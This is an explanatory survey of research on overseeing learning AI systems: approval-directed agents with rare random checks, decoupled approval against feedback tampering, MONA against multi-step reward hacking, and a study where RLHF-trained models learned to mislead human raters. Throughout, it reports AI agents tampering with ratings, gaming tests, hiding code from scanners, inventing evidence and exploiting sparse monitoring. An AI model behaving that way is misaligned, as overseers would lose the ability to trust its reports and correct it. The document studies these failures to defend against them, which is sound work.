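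Christiano's main defense is to give the operator help in reviewing actions. In the detailed proposal, a second learner can challenge an action before it goes ahead. The operator then scores the action and the challenge, and can call on other approval-directed agents while she decides. Christiano distinguished attacks she can recover from, such as a deception that a challenger could expose, from attacks she can't, such as a threat, or a break-in to her computer that registers approval before anyone has consulted the challenger. He said it was unclear how well the design would resist attacks from systems significantly more intelligent than their users. He had earlier recommended passing every output through a slightly less intelligent filter, but dropped the idea because the stronger systems might use those outputs to communicate with the filter.

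The overseer may also have changed before the check begins. The manager reads the system's messages all year, nearly all of them unchecked. Suppose the messages happen to be a little too upbeat, without any incentive to be, and she slowly becomes more lenient. When a check comes, she will rate more leniently than she once would have, and an accurate predictor will predict those lenient ratings. Random checks can't reveal this drift because they rely on her judgment, which has already changed.

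The same difficulty arises with several oracles. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against responding to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question, because the first would then predict a world in which people read the second one's answer. A commenter on the counterfactual oracles post extends this to rival groups that each flip their own coin. When one oracle's answer is hidden, the others' answers are still public, and the oracles may learn from one another. If a thousand of the shop's systems reported to one manager, the 999 she wasn't checking would still affect her mood when she checked the last. The shop could use a reviewer who never sees the systems' ordinary output, though that person would know less about the business.

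Finally, the prediction can be wrong. Christiano wrote that with a strong predictor, any failure comes either from the predictor or from a mistake the human would have made anyway. The Future of Life Institute's *Counterfactual Human Oversight* (2023) describes a $50,000 grant for him to study how to avoid harm from wrong predictions of the operator and how operators can oversee work too complex for them to reason about unaided.

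### How little a rare check can catch

If the shop's system makes ten million decisions, the manager checks about 100 of them, which is enough to notice a common fault. The table shows the chance that she sees a fault at least once, assuming she recognizes it whenever she sees it.

| How often the system commits the fault | Occurrences in ten million decisions | Chance of at least one check |
|---|---|---|
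| 1 in 10 | 1,000,000 | 99.995% |
| 1 in 100 | 100,000 | 63% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 9.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 | 0.01% |

An act that occurs once in a million decisions will happen about ten times, and the odds are 10,000 to 1 that she sees none of them. Even if she checked 1 percent of all decisions, a thousand times as many, she would have to read 100,000 files and would still miss all ten acts about 90 percent of the time. A clean record is also weak evidence. If she finds nothing wrong in all 100 checks, the true fault rate could still be as high as 3 percent (at 95 percent confidence), which would mean 300,000 bad decisions.

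The guarantee about random samples therefore covers only typical behavior. That is enough when errors are minor, as in a system that handles nearly all refunds well, but not when a single act could ruin the company. A participant in the discussion of *Online learning 2 bandit learning with catastrophes* agrees that random sampling won't help identify rare catastrophes. *Learning with catastrophes* calls the problem straightforward if the learner can query a judge who recognizes catastrophes without limit, but rare checks allow very few queries.

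Safety against rare acts then depends on prediction alone. That might be enough, since a system that understands people can know that the manager would reject a transfer of the shop's savings to a stranger without ever having seen her do so. But if the system is wrong about some unusual case, a check will probably not correct it in time, and the act will go ahead whenever the manager doesn't look.

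Ordinary learning also gets little data. Armstrong and O'Rourke give their oracle a reward of zero whenever people read its answer. At Christiano's rate, that would mean 99,999 uninformative zeros for every real score. A commenter in *Problems with counterfactual oracles* worried that a learner might take the zeros as feedback and never learn the task. Christiano's detailed proposal avoids this confusion by skipping those cases, but learning remains slow.

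### Sparse review in practice

Christiano's 0.001 percent no longer looks extreme. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) infer from OpenAI's published figures that the company escalated between 0.001 and 0.01 percent of its internal coding agents' work sessions for review. At Anthropic, automatic monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week and people read about 50 of them, which is about 0.0001 percent of agent activity or less.

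These companies use AI monitors, not random sampling, to choose what people see. This makes sense for rare and conspicuous acts that a random sample would miss, but it gives up Christiano's guarantee. If the monitors consistently overlook some kind of misconduct, people never see an example of it, and they can infer little about the rest from the cases they do read. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which proposes audits of whether staff still understand their company's research, allows auditors to follow warning signs but calls for some of the audits to be random, so that trends remain meaningful. The same mixture seems sensible for checking AI agents.

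Other recent work also selects which cases to send for oversight. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) studies how to call in an expert as rarely as possible while keeping the share of unaudited errors below a set limit. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), the agent decides when to ask a mentor, and the aim is for it to ask less and less often while doing nearly as well as the mentor would. An agent that asks when it is unsure could catch unusual cases that random checks would miss. But this relies on the agent to flag its own doubtful acts, and a system trying to win approval it hasn't earned may not do so.

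No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to test Christiano's scheme on a system that learns from rare random checks by an overseer it could manipulate. The nearest analysis is *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026), in which one AI answers questions, a second flags suspicious answers, and a judge, who may be human, gives a possibly mistaken verdict. The judge also reviews each unflagged answer with probability ρ. This random selection happens after the answer and the flag are fixed, and neither AI can see it, so every answer has at least a probability ρ of being reviewed, whatever the second AI does. Both AIs can be penalized if random review exposes a bad answer.

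If review works as a deterrent, rarer checks require larger penalties. Suppose the AI gains *g* from a bad answer that escapes review and loses *L* from one that is reviewed, and that the probability of review is ρ. The expected loss outweighs the expected gain only when *L* is greater than *g* × (1 − ρ)/ρ. At a ρ of 0.001 percent, the penalty has to be about 100,000 times the gain. Christiano's system needs no such penalty as long as it cares only about the rating it would receive if checked, because *g* is then zero. If training has given it any other reason to pursue what the overseer would refuse, the rarity of checks matters.

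## Decoupled approval: an experiment with feedback the agent can corrupt

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind (2020) built a version of Christiano's idea of rating actions that did not happen into a learning algorithm, and tested it on agents that could interfere with their own ratings. Their paper, *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, combined approval-direction with deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error. As far as they knew, nobody had run experiments on tampering incentives in such agents before.

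Decoupled approval addresses the problem that feedback on an action arrives after the action has taken effect, when the action may already have corrupted the feedback. Rohin Shah, in *Alignment Newsletter*, gives the example of a personal assistant whose developers occasionally ask the user how satisfied he is, save his answers in a file and train the assistant on the file. If the assistant overwrites the file with top marks, training reinforces the overwriting. The developers could ask the user about each action before the assistant takes it, but an agent that learns by trial and error takes far too many actions for that.

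### Two draws from one policy

The agent's policy gives a probability to each action it could take. Ordinary reinforcement learning draws one action from the policy, carries it out, collects a rating and uses the rating to make that action more or less likely. Decoupled approval draws two actions independently. The agent carries out one and asks the overseer about the other, and the rating changes the probability only of the action it asked about. Training is myopic, so later ratings don't affect how an action is reinforced. The overseer's ratings are therefore supposed to take long-term consequences into account.

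Suppose an agent can take one of two actions. The honest action deserves a rating of 1. The corrupting action deserves 0, but taking it adds 5 to the next rating.

| | Rating if asked about the honest act | Rating if asked about the corrupting act |
|---|---|---|
| Agent carries out the honest act | 1 | 0 |
| Agent carries out the corrupting act | 6 | 5 |

In ordinary training, the overseer always rates the act the agent has just carried out, so honesty gets 1, corruption gets 5, and the agent learns to corrupt. With decoupling, if the agent carries out the corrupting act half the time, the honest act gets an average rating of 3.5 (halfway between 1 and 6) and the corrupting act gets 2.5 (halfway between 0 and 5). Corruption raises both averages by 2.5, so the honest act still rates higher by 1. If the agent corrupts with probability p, the averages are 1 + 5p and 5p, so the gap is always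 1.

Only the gap matters for learning. Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy's internal numbers in whatever direction raises the expected rating. With two acts and a probability q of choosing the honest one, the average push towards honesty is

q × (1 − q) × (rating of honest act − rating of corrupting act).

When q is one half, ordinary training gives 0.25 × (1 − 5) = −1, which pushes the agent towards corruption. Decoupled training gives 0.25 × (3.5 − 2.5) = +0.25, the same as the agent would get from uncorrupted ratings of 1 and 0. Uesato and colleagues prove this equality for any number of actions, assuming that corruption adds an amount that may depend on the situation the executed action leads to, but not on which action the overseer is rating. The equality holds on average, so a single update can still favor the corrupting act.

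Independent draws are not quite enough for Q-learning, the other method in the paper. A Q-learning agent keeps a running estimate of each act's rating and usually picks the act with the highest estimate. Its choices change during training, and while it favors the corrupting act, it both carries out that act and asks about it more often. Suppose the agent above chooses the honest act 90 percent of the time in the first half of training and the corrupting act 90 percent of the time in the second half. The honest act's average rating is higher by 1 in both halves (1.5 to 0.5, then 5.5 to 4.5). But most questions about the corrupting act come from the second half, when ratings are inflated, so its average over all of training is 4.1, while the honest act's is only 1.9.

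Uesato and colleagues correct for this by giving more weight to questions the agent was unlikely to ask, which in this example restores the averages of 3.5 and 2.5. They tested the correction on a similar two-act problem with a bonus of 10. The corrected agent favored the honest act for more than 80 percent of training in 98 of 100 runs. This happened in 15 runs when the agent used decoupling without the correction, and in no runs when it did not use decoupling.

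### Apples and movable blocks

The main experiments used REALab, a simulated 3D world that stores feedback in physical objects. The distance between two blocks represents the agent's latest rating, and the agent can push, carry or throw the blocks. Moving one block distorts the next rating, while moving the other distorts all later ratings.

In the "Unlock Door" task, the agent collects small apples in a large room for 1 point each. Standing on a sensor opens a door to a large apple worth 10 points. Taking the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to gather the small ones first.

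The overseer was a neural network rather than a person. The researchers had trained it beforehand with direct access to the true rewards, and it was not designed to penalize tampering. They counted an episode as tampering if the rating the agent observed ever differed from the true one by more than 10. For comparison, they also trained an agent on true rewards that did not pass through the blocks.

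| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Plain approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Plain approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Baseline with feedback it could not corrupt | 6% | 14.8 |

The baseline agent had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6 percent roughly measures how often an agent disturbs them by accident. The decoupled policy-gradient agent matched this figure. The decoupled Q-learning agent tampered twice as often, perhaps because the correction works less well in a neural network. Rohin Shah thought the difference could be noise.

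Each figure averages only two training runs, but the tampering rates differed by less than 3 percentage points between runs, except under standard training, where they differed by 20. So the drops from 18 to 6 percent and from 26 to 12 percent look real. The returns are less conclusive, since decoupling raised the policy-gradient agent's return from 13.4 to 13.7, which is within the variation between runs.

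Plain approval accounted for most of the improvement over standard training. Agents trained with it tampered much less, which Uesato and colleagues attribute to myopic optimization. These agents threw a block if they came across one, but otherwise gathered apples as intended. They had no reason to go out of their way to reach the blocks, because doing so would improve only later ratings. *MONA* (2025) later built a method on the same combination of myopic training and far-sighted approval. Decoupling deals with the remaining case, in which the agent comes across an opportunity to tamper.

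The benefit of decoupling therefore depends on the task. In a second task, "Seek-Avoid", standard training led to tampering in 68 percent of episodes, while all the approval-trained agents, decoupled or not, tampered in 1 to 3 percent. The simulated overseer in that task had learned to avoid tampering, which may explain why decoupling made no visible difference. The advantage was clearest in 1,000 small, randomly generated problems where the corruption was larger than the rewards. Decoupled policy gradient achieved at least 80 percent of the overseer's return in all of them, and plain approval did so in 35 percent.

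The result is more useful because the overseer ignores tampering. A user who is asked whether the assistant should overwrite the satisfaction file only has to see that this doesn't help with anything he wants. As Shah points out, the user doesn't have to realize that overwriting the file would corrupt the training. Methods that rely on catching tampering require much more of the overseer, and adding a tampering detector to standard training did not remove the tampering.

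### When the corruption depends on the question

The blocks in REALab have no connection with the action the overseer is rating, and the same may be true of a human overseer's mood. If a flattering weekly report makes a manager rate everything more generously, decoupling cancels the effect, just as Arthur ignored an action that raised all of Hugh's ratings by 0.2. But much manipulation makes the overseer favor one particular action.

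Suppose the corrupting act now adds 5 only to its own rating, because its description contains a persuasive but misleading argument that sways the overseer whenever they read it. The honest act gets 1 and the corrupting act gets 5, whichever act the agent carries out. These are the same ratings that misled ordinary training. Choosing the act to be rated independently of the act carried out makes no difference, because the overseer is misled by reading the description.

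An act can also cause trouble by changing how the overseer rates that act alone. Uesato and colleagues call such acts "self-aggrandizing". A video service's outrage clips might be an example, if watching them makes a viewer rate only outrage clips more highly. In the numerical example, if carrying out the corrupting act adds 5 only when the next question is about that act, the honest act averages 1 and the corrupting act averages 5p. Training then favors corruption if the agent already corrupts more than one time in five. Below that rate, training makes corruption rarer.

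The table compares these cases with the original case when the agent corrupts the feedback half the time. It also includes an action that replaces every rating with a 5, as overwriting a file might.

| What the corrupting act does | Honest act's average | Corrupting act's average | Training favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 5 to any rating | 3.5 | 2.5 | Honesty |
| Replaces any rating with 5 | 3 | 2.5 | Honesty |
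| Adds 5 only to ratings of itself, once carried out | 1 | 2.5 | Corruption |
| Adds 5 through its own description | 1 | 5 | Corruption |

Overwriting violates the theorem's assumption, but the conclusion still holds because the honest act stays ahead whenever the agent leaves the file alone. Uesato and colleagues concede that the assumption is too strong for many real settings, and suspect that decoupling still works if the agent is unlikely enough to choose a self-aggrandizing act. The third row supports this, since the guarantee fails there only when p is above one fifth. But this condition doesn't protect against a persuasive description, which works even if the agent never carries out the act.

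The paper's opening example contains both kinds of corruption. An assistant makes its user easier to satisfy, either by giving him a general habit of rating highly or by shifting him towards preferences that follow simple rules. The theorem covers the general habit. Simpler preferences would raise the ratings of some actions and lower those of others, and the proof doesn't show that the assistant would avoid changing the user's preferences in this way.

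A chatbot's actions are text, so a rater asked to judge a persuasive message has to read it and can be persuaded by it. In standard RLHF, raters already compare answers that need never reach a user, and they can still be misled. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) examines how RLHF can end up optimizing misaligned biases when the model's own outputs shape the preference data. Such a bias is part of the answers the raters see, so a second, independent sample from the same model would contain it too.

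Decoupled approval therefore defends against tampering and against general changes in the overseer's generosity, but not against a misleading case for a particular action. When Kumar, Uesato and colleagues shared drafts on the forum LessWrong, they described the algorithm as closely related to approval-direction and to counterfactual oracles. But an oracle's answer is hidden, whereas someone has to read the proposal, as the shop's manager did. One reader of the drafts was somewhat nervous about relying on a handwritten model of what reliable feedback is, and the persuasion case shows that this worry was justified.

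### From a simulated approver to a human one

Both the theorem and the experiments assume that the overseer's uncorrupted ratings are accurate. The network in REALab could supply such ratings because it had learned from the true rewards. A human overseer would have to predict an action's consequences, often without seeing them happen. Uesato and colleagues note that decoupling may make this harder, since the overseer must rate actions the agent doesn't take.

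People would find it easier to rate larger actions, such as sending a robot to a particular place, than commands to individual motors. But a larger action gives the agent more room to tamper within a single step, which myopic training alone can't prevent. The researchers see this as a reason to use decoupling. Larger actions are also likely to give the agent a chance to persuade the rater, because they usually need longer descriptions.

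The agents needed about 100 million steps of experience. A person rating one action every second, day and night, would take more than three years to rate that many. According to the paper, earlier approval-based systems learned the Atari game *Bowling* and simple levels in *Minecraft* from under 15 minutes of human feedback, though they weren't designed to resist tampering.

REALab also resets the blocks after every episode. Shah objects that real tampering may be permanent. If the assistant overwrites the program that calculates its reward, every later rating is corrupt, and it is too late to fix the problem by not reinforcing the act. In the example where corruption replaces each rating with a 5, permanent corruption would give both acts a 5 forever, and the agent would learn nothing more. Decoupling is more useful when each act does a little damage that adds up over time, because the agent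 then stops before the total becomes serious.

An agent that learns from experience has to try tampering before training can discourage it. Shah expects a more advanced system to reason about its options beforehand, so removing the incentive might keep it from ever tampering. This would protect much better, but it depends on the system reasoning from the incentives its designers intended. Uesato and colleagues leave open whether an agent trained with well-designed checks could still have an incentive to tamper in situations it never encountered in training.

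## MONA: short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

In REALab, short-sighted training combined with far-sighted approval reduced tampering more than decoupling did. In January 2025, Farquhar, Varma, Lindner and colleagues at Google DeepMind turned this combination into *MONA* ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), a training method for language models. It is meant to prevent hacks that an agent prepares several steps in advance, including ones the overseer would never notice.

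The researchers distinguish two types of reward hacking. Single-step reward hacking happens within one evaluated action, such as a chatbot giving an answer that flatters the user's opinion. Multi-step reward hacking needs at least two actions that earn a high score together but would not earn it separately. For example, a programming agent might write weak tests and then a program that passes only those tests. Writing the tests would gain it little without the program, which would fail a proper test.

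Multi-step hacks worry the researchers more, because an early action can weaken the checks on later ones, and a long series of actions can lead the agent into situations its overseer doesn't understand. When developers notice a hack, they usually change the reward. But under ordinary training, penalizing visible misconduct may teach the agent to hide it. *MONA* gives the example of an agent that discovers it can make money by emailing ransomware. If a scanner detects the malicious code and the agent loses reward, it may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it.

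MONA is meant to keep the agent to strategies its overseer already understands, whereas much research on oversight is meant to help people understand more of what an AI does.

### What each method rewards

An agent works through a task in steps. At each step, it faces a situation s and takes an action a. The methods differ in what training maximizes when it adjusts that action.

| Method | Quantity that training maximizes |
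|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | r(s, a) + E[γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + … + γⁿ·rₙ] |
| MONA | rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a) |

In the first row, r(s, a) is the reward for the action itself, and r₁ to rₙ are the rewards for the agent's n remaining actions. The formula uses an expected value, E, because the rest of the task is uncertain. The discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1, can make distant rewards count for less.

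In the second row, rᴵ is the immediate reward for what the action achieves, and rᴬ is the approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. An agent trained with MONA can still carry out long plans, but its foresight has to come from the overseer.

Suppose the programming agent can write thorough tests or feeble ones. The overseer gives the thorough tests 0.09 and the feeble ones 0.08, out of a possible 0.1. The agent's program will then earn 0.6 if the tests are thorough and 1.0 if they are feeble. Ordinary training with γ equal to 1 adds the two rewards, so the agent learns to write feeble tests, which total 1.08 against 0.69 for thorough ones. MONA leaves out the later reward, so the agent learns to write thorough tests, which score 0.09 against 0.08. The overseer only has to rate the feeble tests slightly lower, even if it doesn't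 recognize them as part of a hack.

Theorem 3.1 in *MONA* states the general result using causal influence diagrams, which trace incentives along arrows from actions to rewards. Ordinary training counts all later rewards, so the agent has an incentive to influence the current state and reward and every later one. Under MONA, it keeps the incentive to influence the current state, the immediate reward and the current approval. It loses the incentive to influence later states and rewards, because no path through them leads to the immediate reward or the current approval.

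The agent still has an incentive to manipulate the current approval because, as the researchers acknowledge, it can gain by making a human rater think an action will turn out well. In the example, if a reassuring comment raised the feeble tests' rating to 0.10, MONA would favor them too. The researchers also say that MONA cannot solve sycophancy when a chatbot chooses a single response to match the user's beliefs.

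MONA therefore helps against only some routes to unearned approval. A video service trained this way would gain nothing by spending a year changing a viewer's tastes, but an assistant would still gain as much as before by misdescribing its work.

In a June 2025 interview with Daniel Filan, host of the podcast AXRP, Lindner said that current RLHF is "kind of MONA already" because it typically optimizes a single response. Yet chatbots trained this way have become sycophantic. Lindner expects MONA to matter for agents that work for long periods. Instead of letting an agent work for a day and rating the result, developers might stop it after an hour and judge whether its approach is good.

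Step length is a compromise here too, because longer steps let the agent discover better strategies but give it more room to deceive the overseer. Lindner would choose the longest step in which the model can't cause catastrophic harm or set up something irreversible. Filan pointed out that an AI may not need long to corrupt its oversight through something like sycophancy.

The theorem concerns incentives, but an agent can hack without an incentive to do so. It may have acquired a tendency to hack before this training began, or it may find a hack by chance because the first step looks good. Suppose one course of action gives rewards of 1, then −10, then 100, and another gives −1, then 10, then −100. An agent that looks one step ahead chooses the first course, for a total reward of 91. An agent that looks two steps ahead compares totals of −9 and 9 and chooses the second. If the 100 came from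 a hack, the more short-sighted agent would find it. The researchers consider such accidents unlikely and much less dangerous than a deliberate search for hacks, but they could not find satisfactory assumptions that would rule them out.

### An agent that writes its own tests

The programming example is based on an experiment with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model. The model read a problem, wrote ten tests for it, and wrote a program to pass them. A fixed copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash rated whether each test was valid and correct, but was not told to check whether the tests covered the whole problem. The reward for the program was the share of tests it passed, minus a small penalty for length. The researchers told the model to act as a bad programmer because Google had already trained it so heavily on similar problems that it would otherwise have had little to learn.

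They ran each method with ten random seeds and identical rewards. The methods differed only in whether the program's score also reinforced the choice of tests. Ordinary training scored higher than MONA on the measured reward but lower on good-quality held-out tests.

After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. When the problem was to sort a list of numbers, it tested only the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order, and submitted a program that returned its input unchanged. Later it submitted programs that always returned the same value. The MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list.

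Filan wondered why MONA agents didn't write trivial tests too. Such tests are the easiest to write, and they are correct, so a rater that checks only correctness should give them full marks. Lindner thought the main reason was probably that the rating model, despite its instructions, probably rated varied tests somewhat higher. He doubted that the agent would learn to write trivial tests even without this preference, since nothing would push it towards them, but his team had not tried rewarding correctness alone.

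MONA therefore succeeded here partly because the overseer slightly disliked the first step of the hack. Lindner considers this realistic, because people tend to find ten copies of one test odd even if they can't say why. That seems right for clumsy preparations, but a more capable agent might prepare a hack with tests that look thorough.

The experiment also contained a single-step hack that MONA isn't designed to prevent. Even with good tests, the agent sometimes wrote a program that listed the expected answers one by one, and the researchers used the length penalty to discourage this. They argue that a hack confined to one step is usually easier to find and fix, since the overseer has less to inspect.

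The researchers used a small gridworld to study longer plans. The agent is supposed to push one box into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it detects this. Each box earns a point, so an agent can earn two by blocking the camera with a box and then pushing both boxes in. Approval for each action was based on the expected performance, from that point on, of a policy that always pushes in a single box. Agents trained to look one step ahead behaved as intended, while those that looked far enough ahead learned to block the camera.

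MONA could also remove a hack that an agent had already learned. When the researchers started with an agent that always blocked the camera, training with MONA made it stop. This suggests that MONA changes the agent's incentives and doesn't merely keep it from discovering the hack.

### Approval that depends on results

An overseer might prefer to find out whether an action works rather than guess. Suppose that after the agent writes its tests, a frozen copy of the model writes the program, and the overseer uses the program's score as approval for the tests. This resembles decoupled approval, because the agent being trained no longer cooperates with its own future self. But weak tests help the frozen copy score well, so they now earn more approval than thorough ones. The later reward is therefore back in the objective as part of rᴬ.

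In an experiment with loan applications, MONA prevented a multi-step hack that ordinary training produced, but hacking returned when approval depended on a frozen model's decision. The researchers conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, not on what actually happens.

This conflicts with a proposal to reduce sycophancy by giving feedback after outcomes are known. Seeing the outcome can expose an answer that merely sounded good, but feedback based on outcomes also rewards an agent for arranging ones that look good. The researchers would not let outcomes affect the approval, and would counter single-step hacks with other methods, such as AI assistance for the overseer.

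*MONA* describes six ways of constructing approval, listed here roughly from safest to least safe.

| How the overseer arrives at approval | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| Predicts how they would finish the task themselves, and approves actions that would help them | The agent can use only plans the overseer could complete |
| Predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues, without seeing what it does next | A misleading action can still look useful |
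| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market or a research team | The predictor may foresee a high reward without mentioning that a hack will produce it |
| Finishes the task themselves, in a simulator or in reality, and uses their own score | The agent can nudge them into completing a hack unknowingly |
| Has the AI finish the task in a simulator and judges the consequences | Only hacks that rely on details missing from the simulator lose their reward |
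| Has the AI finish the task in reality and repeats the calculations of ordinary training | The result is ordinary reinforcement learning |

The researchers expect the second construction to be the right choice in many cases, and they used it in their main experiments. It restricts the agent less than the first. They support the ranking mostly with argument, and they left it to others to test the whole range in a realistic setting.

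The third construction shows how adding expertise can fail to protect an overseer. Traders in a prediction market make money by forecasting the reward correctly, whatever produces it. If they notice that the agent has prepared a hack, they will bet on a high reward, and the overseer will take the price as evidence that the agent's plan is good.

### Hacking an imagined future

An overseer who never sees the outcome of an action usually still imagines it. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, criticized short-sighted training on these grounds in 2020, and Filan later put the argument to Lindner. Suppose an AI writes a novel one paragraph at a time. To judge the opening, the overseer imagines the rest of the book, which will contain propaganda in favor of AI. The overseer may be persuaded by the imagined propaganda, or may notice only that the book will sell. Either way, they approve of the opening,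 and training reinforces the first step of a manipulative plan.

Lindner accepted that such a plan could earn the most approval even under MONA, but he replied that training is unlikely to find it. Training improves an agent through small changes, each of which has to earn more approval than the alternatives, and he expected the early steps of a hack to look strange to people.

Filan answered with an admittedly unrealistic story in which small changes are enough. An AI that makes chemicals happens to produce one that is slightly intoxicating. The overseer imagines taking it, feeling good and giving a thumbs-up, and so gives a thumbs-up now. Each slightly stronger chemical then earns a little more approval. Lindner had no argument against this case. He said the overseer's expected future rating had influenced the present one, and that designers have to prevent this when they construct the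 approval. He added that someone who watched a simulation of themselves taking the chemical and then approving would be more suspicious than someone who had already taken it.

According to Filan, MONA fails when the overseer can tell that a plan will earn high reward but not that it will do so by bad means. An overseer who doesn't foresee the reward has no reason to approve of the preparations for a hack, and one who foresees both the reward and the hack will disapprove. Lindner thought such partial foresight was uncommon outside cases like prediction markets, because he found it hard to imagine someone who predicts the future very well but misses what is wrong with the steps leading there.

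It may be more common than he thinks. Filan's other example was an AI that sets up a company or a computer program to pursue some goal. The overseer can see that the company or program will probably reach the goal, but not how. Managers approve such plans whenever they set a sales target and leave the methods to someone else.

Ngo also raised a dilemma about competence. To train an agent to build rockets, an overseer must approve of the right bolts months before the launch, which requires detailed foresight. An overseer with that much foresight can probably also foresee what the agent will tell them along the way, and may be swayed by it. An overseer with less foresight is harder to manipulate in this way but can't train the agent to build the rocket.

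A result in *MONA* gives this some mathematical support. If the approval equals the future reward that the best possible policy would earn, MONA produces a policy that is optimal for the ordinary reward. The paper offers this as proof that short-sighted training need not make an agent less capable. But if the best policy for a flawed reward is a hack, approval based on perfect foresight of that reward trains the agent to hack. MONA's safety therefore depends on the overseer either failing to foresee the reward from hacking or refusing to count it. In the gridworld, the approval came from a policy that never pushes in a second box, so blocking the camera earned nothing extra.

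A human overseer can refuse to count a reward, because people care about how an agent gets its results as well as the results themselves. This refusal is the best answer to the dilemma, though it works only for misconduct the overseer can recognize. The dilemma is also less severe where judging a step requires little forecasting. Lindner said he often recognizes excellent research proposals that he would never have thought of, and he expects an agent trained on such judgments to become a better researcher than he is. Another result in the paper supports a modest version of this hope. If approval is based on how well an expert would do after each action, the MONA agent earns at least as much reward as the expert.

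Like Arthur, an agent trained with MONA misses some good strategies that its overseer doesn't understand. The researchers' example is move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Filan, who follows computer Go, was less sure that MONA would have missed it. Lee thought hard about the move, and commentators found it unusual but not foolish, so a top professional might have approved it where a good amateur would not. Filan suggested training a Go program on a strong amateur's judgment of positions to measure how far it could surpass its overseer.

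In January 2025 the researchers did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time, which they thought developers could still monitor and correct. Lindner later said he most wanted a realistic demonstration, since nobody would build a coding agent the way the researchers had in the experiment.

Lindner also wanted to know what kinds of error in the approval MONA can withstand. In the gridworld, random errors did surprisingly little harm. They made the agent less competent, but training it to look a few more steps ahead restored its performance without causing it to hack. He considers random errors fairly benign and worries more about systematic errors that happen to reward the preparations for a hack. Manipulation produces systematic errors, because a persuaded overseer errs in favor of whatever persuaded them.

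*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) studies imperfect approval in the same gridworld. It compares ordinary training with MONA under perfect, noisy and deliberately misspecified approval, and under approval learned from examples. In the learned version, one model estimates the probability that a step belongs to the intended behavior, another estimates the probability that it belongs to a hack, and the difference between them is the approval. This is a more realistic source of approval than a perfect policy, but the second model must be trained on examples of hacking, whereas MONA's original appeal was that it could prevent hacks nobody had recognized.

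## Models trained by human raters that learned to mislead them

Under both MONA and standard RLHF, an AI can win approval within a single step by misdescribing its work. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether models would learn to mislead real people this way. They trained two language models with RLHF and asked paid raters to judge answers from before and after the training. The models got little better at their tasks, but the raters approved many more of their wrong answers.

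### Three minutes for a long passage

The reading task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages roughly 5,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). The model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. In the programming task, APPS, the model wrote a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed all of the problem's unit tests, each of which ran the program on one input and checked the output. Problems had 34 tests on average. The starting models, Llama-2-7B and Deepseek-Coder-7B, were small even for 2024.

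For the reading questions, the researchers tried two reward models, a task-specific one trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and a general one trained on data from ChatbotArena, a website where users compare answers from two models. There were too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model. Raters usually wrote two or three simple tests to check a program, so the researchers rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This rule agreed with the raters' verdicts (a correlation of 0.59) almost as well as the raters agreed with one another (0.63).

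The 35 raters for the reading task were mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They had three minutes per question and could refer to the passage, which most people would need about 15 minutes to read. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering rated the programs. They had ten minutes for each one and could run it on their own tests. Raters earned more for correct verdicts and were not told which model had produced an answer.

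The table compares the raters' verdicts before and after training. Its third column covers only questions that the model got wrong both times.

| Task and reward | Raters' error rate | Wrong answers that raters approved | Change in overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% | +6.0 points |
| Reading, general reward | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% | +9.4 points |
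| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% | +14.3 points |

Accuracy hardly changed after training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll put accuracy on the reading task with the general reward at about 52 percent before training and about 50 percent after, which is no better than guessing between two options. On the programming task, accuracy started at about 35 percent.

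After the model was trained on the task-specific reward, the raters judged its answers less accurately than a coin toss would have. Overall approval rose by only 6 points, so if the model's accuracy held steady, they must also have rejected more right answers. The raters used their full three minutes on the reading questions both before and after the model was trained, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540), so laziness doesn't explain the errors. Between 71 and 90 percent of raters made more errors after training, depending on the task and reward, so the result didn't come from a few gullible people.

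### What the misleading answers looked like

Both versions of the reading model made up evidence, but the untrained version's was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. In one case the trained model defended a wrong answer about open-access journals with invented quotations full of economic statistics. The rater agreed and cited the statistics as the reason. The trained model also picked real fragments of the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer, which could mislead even a rater who checked them. Its arguments were also more consistent. The untrained model sometimes started by defending answer A and ended by defending B, so raters could easily see that something was wrong.

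The trained programming model wrote wrong programs that passed all the tests the raters thought of, usually three to five. One such program passed 26.8 percent of the official tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3 percent, but failed the rater's first test and so looked worse. The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, with more tangled logic and fewer of the small named functions that help a reader find a mistake. They had fewer of the obvious mistakes that raters look for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

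The models misled their raters mostly through one-sided arguments and flattering presentation. The programs the models wrote are more worrying, because the raters could run them and were still misled.

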